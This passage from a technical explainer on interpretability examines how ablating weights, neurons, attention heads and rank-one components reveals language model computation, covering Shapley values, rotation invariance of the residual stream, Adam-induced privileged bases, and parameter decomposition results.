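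In a second task, the damage had a different cause. Given a prompt of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should choose a later year. Removing 30% of the neurons by size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads by size left it at 66.1%. In the intact model, neuron layers make the largest direct contributions to this answer, so pruning neurons removed part of the computation, whereas in the name task it mainly damaged the information that the heads use.

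### Testing sets of parts

For two parts, a researcher can find the interaction by removing each part separately and then both together:

interaction = joint effect − effect of the first − effect of the second

One layer of Llama-2-7B has about 60.6 million pairs of neurons, and testing pairs can still miss a function that three neurons share. Gong and colleagues instead remove one chosen set and then test every other part against it, which takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidate heads. The result includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the chosen set, but it doesn't separate them or cover other sets.

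Removing sets of parts can also test a claim that certain parts are unimportant. Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together isn't enough, because the pair that contributes +5 and −5 would wrongly pass. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which any subset of parts that includes all the important ones must reproduce the output. The pair fails this test when only the +5 connection is removed. With 30 supposedly unimportant parts, there are more than a billion subsets to check, so the method samples them, and it removes parts partially as well as completely.

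Shapley values summarise a part's effect over many sets in one number. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the parts in S are present. Starting with no parts, add them one at a time in a random order and record how much performance changes when part i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

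φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The values add up to the difference in performance between the full network and one with all n parts missing. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which Gong and colleagues cite, applies this idea to neurons.

Shapley values give duplicates credit that single ablations miss. Suppose accuracy is 50% with both duplicates missing and 100% with at least one present. Whichever duplicate is added first raises accuracy by 50 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 25 points. But this average can hide how the parts work together, because two neurons that jointly determine a class can also get 25 points each.

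| | Duplicates | Two neurons needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with one | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of removing one | 0 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value of each | 25 points | 25 points |

The Shapley values are identical, even though one pair still works after losing either member and the other needs both. Single and joint ablations distinguish the two cases.

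Computing exact Shapley values also requires measuring performance with every possible set of parts. GPT-2-Small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but one order of the model's 36,864 neurons still requires about 36,864 evaluations, and a reliable average needs many orders.

Most of those evaluations would also use badly damaged networks. When neurons are added in a random order, at least 30% are still missing for the first 70% of the steps. Removing 30% of GPT-2's neurons was enough to reverse or seriously weaken the name movers. A neuron's Shapley value on this task would therefore depend heavily on what it does in networks that can no longer do the task, and could differ greatly from its effect in the intact model.

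## Does the answer depend on the units chosen?

All the ablations so far remove units that come with the network's architecture, such as weights, neurons and attention heads. But a weight connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and we can change those coordinates without changing what the model computes. Each neuron then behaves as before, but its individual weights have new values. The result of removing one weight therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which doesn't affect the result of removing a whole neuron.

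### Rotating the residual stream

The ReLU neuron in the first worked example has inputs (2, 1), incoming weights (0.5, 1) and a bias of 0.5. Its total depends on the inputs only through a dot product, which is the sum of each weight times its input. Rotating the input and weight vectors by the same angle doesn't change the dot product. For example, rotating both 63.4 degrees clockwise changes the weights to (1.118, 0) and the inputs to (1.789, −1.342), and the dot product is still 2.

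| What goes to zero | Total, original coordinates | Total, rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The first incoming weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The second incoming weight | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All incoming weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two weights look equally important in the original coordinates. After the rotation, only the first weight has any effect, although the neuron's output for each input is unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, for any one vector of incoming weights, some rotation likewise puts its whole length into a single coordinate, and zeroing that weight then has the same effect as zeroing all 4,096. The estimate that one weight has 1/4,096 of the effect assumes coordinates in which the contributions are spread out.

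Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a whole transformer can be rotated in this way. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves all lengths and dot products. The argument has four steps:

1. Multiply every vector that the model adds to the residual stream by Q. These include the token embeddings and the neurons' outgoing weight vectors.
2. Multiply every vector that reads from the stream by Q too. These include the neurons' incoming weight vectors and the final matrix's vector for each token.
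3. The stream is now Qx instead of x. It has the same length as before, so the normalisation before each layer divides it by the same number.
4. Each neuron's dot product is (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x, so its activation a is unchanged. The neuron now adds aQu to the stream, which is the rotated version of au.

Attention heads also read the stream through dot products, so their behavior doesn't change, and neither do the logits. Because every layer shares one stream, the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the final matrix, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

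The proof requires normalisation to treat all directions alike. Most models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising, which ties the calculation to particular coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models so that they can run in 4-bit arithmetic, first folds these gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the coordinates' average. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this treats the direction in which all the coordinates are equal differently from the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the problem by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

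Ablating a neuron removes its output au from the original stream and the rotated output Q(au) from the rotated one. The later layers respond in the same way, so loss, logits and KL divergence change by the same amount. Virtual weights also stay the same, because they are dot products. Zeroing one outgoing weight has a different effect after rotation, because coordinate 5 of the rotated stream is a different direction from coordinate 5 of the original. If a random rotation spread Llama-7B's super weight across 4,096 rows, zeroing the weight in one row would remove, on average, about 1/4,096 of what the super weight adds along its original direction.

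We can't rotate the neurons, because the activation function acts on each one separately and mixing them would change the result. We can only reorder or rescale them. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. A method that prunes by weight size could then choose different weights to remove, but zeroing any given weight has the same effect as before.

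Ashkboos and colleagues use the freedom to rotate the residual stream to compress models. They align its coordinates with the directions in which activations vary most, then delete the coordinates with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tests. How much deleting a coordinate harms performance therefore depends heavily on which directions the coordinates follow.

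### Why training can favour some coordinates

Trained models often concentrate a large residual-stream signal in a few coordinates, as super weights and massive activations show. If the coordinates were arbitrary, we would expect the signal to be spread over many of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why this concentration occurs.

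Their model had 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 coordinates wide. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had values above 6 in magnitude, far in the tails of the distribution. To avoid relying on this threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model's coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

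Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, but a version that treated all directions alike produced similar ones. They then rotated the weights of a trained model to see whether it depended on its original coordinates. The loss, about 3.02 nats, rose on average by much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds. The model therefore didn't need its original coordinates to work, even with rounding errors.

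Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations, but not in the stream's coordinates. When every connection to the stream had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. By elimination, the researchers suspected that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, caused the outliers. Adam can favor particular coordinates because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight, unlike plain gradient descent, which takes steps proportional to the gradient.

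Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near 0, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. The result is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in this small model. Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive, but it doesn't establish that Adam accounts for all the outliers in large models.

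The special coordinates weaken the rotation argument as a practical objection to single-weight ablation. A decisive weight in the trained coordinates can show where training concentrated a connection. This is a fact about the trained model, not about the function alone, because a rotated copy computes the same function without that weight. Models trained to be sparse are an even clearer case, since a random rotation would make most of the zeros in their residual-facing matrices nonzero and destroy the simple rules for single weights.

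A researcher could measure how special the coordinates are by repeating an experiment on a rotated copy of the network. The neuron effects should match to within rounding error, so comparing them would also test the code. If single-weight effects are much more unequal in the trained coordinates than in the rotated ones, training has favoured the trained coordinates.

### Five features in two dimensions

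A small model of superposition lets us compare weights, units and rank-one components exactly. It has five inputs, two hidden units and five outputs, and its task is to reproduce whichever input is active. An encoder matrix turns input i into a two-dimensional vector f_i, and a separate decoder matrix computes output j as

output_j = ReLU(f_j · h)

where h is the hidden vector. The five vectors point to the corners of a pentagon:

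- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (0.309, 0.951)
- Feature 3: (−0.809, 0.588)
- Feature 4: (−0.809, −0.588)
- Feature 5: (0.309, −0.951)

When feature 2 has a value of 1, h is (0.309, 0.951) and output 2 is 0.309² + 0.951² = 1. Outputs 1 and 3 are 0.309, because their vectors are 72 degrees from vector 2. Outputs 4 and 5 would be −0.809, but the ReLU sets them to zero. A bias of −0.309 on each output would bring outputs 1 and 3 to zero, but we leave it out to keep the arithmetic simple.

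Zeroing the first encoder weight of feature 2 changes h to (0, 0.951), which leaves output 2 at 0.951² = 0.905. Zeroing the second weight instead changes h to (0.309, 0), which leaves output 2 at 0.095. Output 1 is still 0.309, so the damaged network responds more strongly for feature 1 than for feature 2, the active feature.

Removing the second hidden unit removes its contribution to every feature at once. When we activate the features one at a time, their own outputs are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095. Features 3 and 4 also become indistinguishable, because both now give h = (−0.809, 0). Feature 1 keeps its output of 1 because it never used that unit.

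A rank-one component reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. The encoder is a sum of five such components, where component i reads input i and writes f_i. Removing component 2 deletes feature 2 and leaves the other four features unchanged.

Now we rotate the pentagon anticlockwise by 18 degrees in both the encoder and the decoder. Feature 2 moves to (0, 1) and feature 1 to (0.951, 0.309). The angles between features stay the same, so the network gives the same outputs for every input. As before, we activate features 1 to 5 one at a time, and the table lists each feature's own output.

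| What we remove | Original pentagon | Rotated by 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Feature 2's first encoder weight | 1, 0.905, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Feature 2's second encoder weight | 1, 0.095, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| The second hidden unit | 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655, 0.095 | 0.905, 0, 0.905, 0.345, 0.345 |
| Feature 2's rank-one component | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

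After the rotation, feature 2's first encoder weight is zero and its second weight makes up the whole component. A researcher who ablated the second weight would correctly find that it has one clear function in these coordinates. In the original pentagon, no single encoder weight carries all of feature 2. Only ablating the rank-one component gives the same result in both sets of coordinates.

The hidden-unit result changes too. This doesn't contradict what we found for neurons, because these hidden units have no activation function, so we can rotate them like coordinates of the residual stream. The five outputs each have a ReLU, and removing one of them deletes the same feature whatever the rotation.

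### Finding components in a trained network

We know the right components in advance for the pentagon, but not for a language model. We can write the same weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition searches for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Its first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), used gradient-based estimates to decide which components mattered for each input. Each component could cover all the parameters of the network, so storing one took as much memory as the network itself. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, from later in 2025, saved memory by splitting each matrix W separately:

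W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Component c takes the dot product of its input with V_c, multiplies U_c by the result, and adds this to the output. Δ is the part of the matrix that the components don't capture, and it is trained to be small. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. In the pentagon model, the method recovers the five features' components.

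To ablate a component, the researchers multiply it by a mask m_c between 0 and 1. A second network predicts each component's causal importance g_c for the current input and position. If g_c is 1, the component has to stay fully on, and if g_c is 0, its mask can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the output much. Training lowers the total importance while keeping the masked model's predictions close to the original's. The stochastic version draws each mask at random between g_c and 1.

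*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds masks chosen by an adversary. At each stage, gradient ascent searches for the permitted combination of masks that damages the predictions most, and the components are then trained to withstand it. The method also penalises components that are important too often, because a single rank-one component can otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms that work on different inputs.

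The pair of opposing connections would pass a test that only removes all the unimportant parts together. So would a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training set. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text, and the method marks the other components as unimportant on that text. Removing them all leaves the correct output, but the decomposition is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the model works. If the test can also leave the other components partly on, they interfere with the output and the decomposition fails.

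### Results from a 67-million-parameter model

Researchers used the adversarial version to decompose all but the embedding and final matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components in the other 24 matrices, and about 10,000 of them were ever important. On average, 205 were important at any one token, or 2.1% of those 10,000.

Many components had recognisable roles. The researchers tested two of them on the prompt "< u , v", where the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one component lowered this to 0.158, and removing the other lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046 and raised the probability of other closing symbols. The loss on the correct token rose by 1.24 and 0.81 nats in the separate removals and by 2.48 nats in the joint removal. The joint increase is larger than the sum of the separate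 increases, so even these components have cross terms.

A single component can also span several of the architecture's own units. One pair of components makes several attention heads in the second layer attend to the preceding few tokens, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced that behaviour in all of those heads. A component of the down projection usually reads from many neurons, so removing it takes away part of what each of those neurons contributes, and ablating a neuron damages every component that reads from it. A label for a component therefore doesn't carry over to any one of its neurons.

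The researchers also edited a component that responds to the start of emoticons, to make the model complete them with "o", a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained small corrections to the same matrix. A correction trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit at the same strength. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby tokens but more across the rest of the text. The researchers deliberately picked a task that seemed to involve only a few components, so this is a favourable case for the edit.

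### How faithful the components are

If the components describe the model well, keeping only the important ones should give nearly the same loss. The table also converts each loss into training compute by finding how far through training the original model had the same loss. All the decomposed versions leave out Δ.

| Components switched on | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
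| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each one at its importance value | 2.99 | 9.4% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.99 makes the model no better than it was less than a tenth of the way through training, so the smaller set of components misses a substantial part of what the model learned.

The adversarial test is harder still. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8 from the original predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal to the model's predictions.

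A small set of components can be misleading. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the components needed for this answer, once with adversarial masks and once without. The table gives the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

| Components kept | All others off | Others at random strengths | Others set by the adversary |
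|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. Together they are enough to produce "her", but the adversarial result shows that they are far from a full account of the computation. Even the set of 150 gives "her" a probability of 1.000 with everything else off, much higher than in the original model. The search rewarded a high probability on "her", so keeping components that favour other words would not have improved the score.

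### Components of the model or of the method?

The researchers train the components to be simple and to matter on few inputs, so it isn't surprising that many are easy to describe. Someone could reasonably object that the results reflect these training goals as much as the model. For example, we can split a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies two numbers unchanged, into one component for each coordinate, or into one for each of any other two perpendicular directions. If every input needs both components, no data can support one split over another. Only their sum is well defined, so the researchers have to recombine components that are always important together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes a method for this, but it ignores links between token positions and has a setting that the researchers did not tune carefully.

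The choice of penalties is also uncertain. The researchers say that rank one and infrequent use are only stand-ins for computational simplicity, and that they have no reason to think these are the best choice. The network that predicts importance may also perform part of the computation when it chooses which components to switch on. A predictor that switched on a "her" component only after female nouns would have worked out the gender itself. Random and adversarial masks make this harder, since they may also leave the component on when it isn't needed, but the adversarial results are weak, so it could still happen.

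However, when the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, which imitate a layer with a larger set of units, split their units into narrower ones as they grew. The stable count suggests that the method doesn't use more components simply because more are available, although a different penalty might give a different stable count. The components also gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training goal, but the components still did better on tests that differed from their training.

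It is also unclear how much robustness to demand. If the requirement is too weak, explanations of separate inputs won't combine into an explanation of the whole model, but a requirement that is too strict lets an adversary add up many small, accidental interactions and reject a decomposition that most people would accept. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations people intend to carry out.

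The most direct way to tell whether components belong to the model or come from the decomposition's training goal would be to vary the method. Researchers could decompose one model with several random seeds and penalties, match up the resulting components, and check whether they predict the same effects for new ablations. Components that recur and make the same predictions across all these runs would be much more likely to belong to the model.

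### Sparse factors as an alternative

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) choose units more simply, by approximating a matrix W as a product AB of two factors that both contain many zeros. Each unit between A and B is a rank-one component that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method needs no second network to identify which units matter for each input, and fitting one matrix takes less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives use.

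Researchers replaced one neuron-layer matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B, and searched for units involved in tasks such as choosing a name or a pronoun. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than circuits made from transcoder units or a modified form of the adversarial components. They modified the adversarial method because its original form didn't reproduce the model closely enough for a fair comparison.

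These units also depend on the training goal, since fitting a matrix's weights and fitting its outputs lead to different factors. For one GPT-2 matrix at 75% sparsity, fitting the weights directly gave a relative weight error of 0.366. Fitting the outputs on real text gave a larger weight error, 0.415, but better model predictions. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units can also depend on the starting point, the text and the chosen sparsity. Ablating a unit also tests the approximation AB rather than the original matrix. When they replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small with such approximations, the loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44.

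Their measure of circuit size also brings back the dependence on coordinates. In a down projection, each unit reads from individual neurons and writes to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would leave the connections to neurons unchanged but would turn most of the zeros on the output side into nonzero weights. The same circuit would then have many more connections, even though removing any of its units would have the same effect as before.
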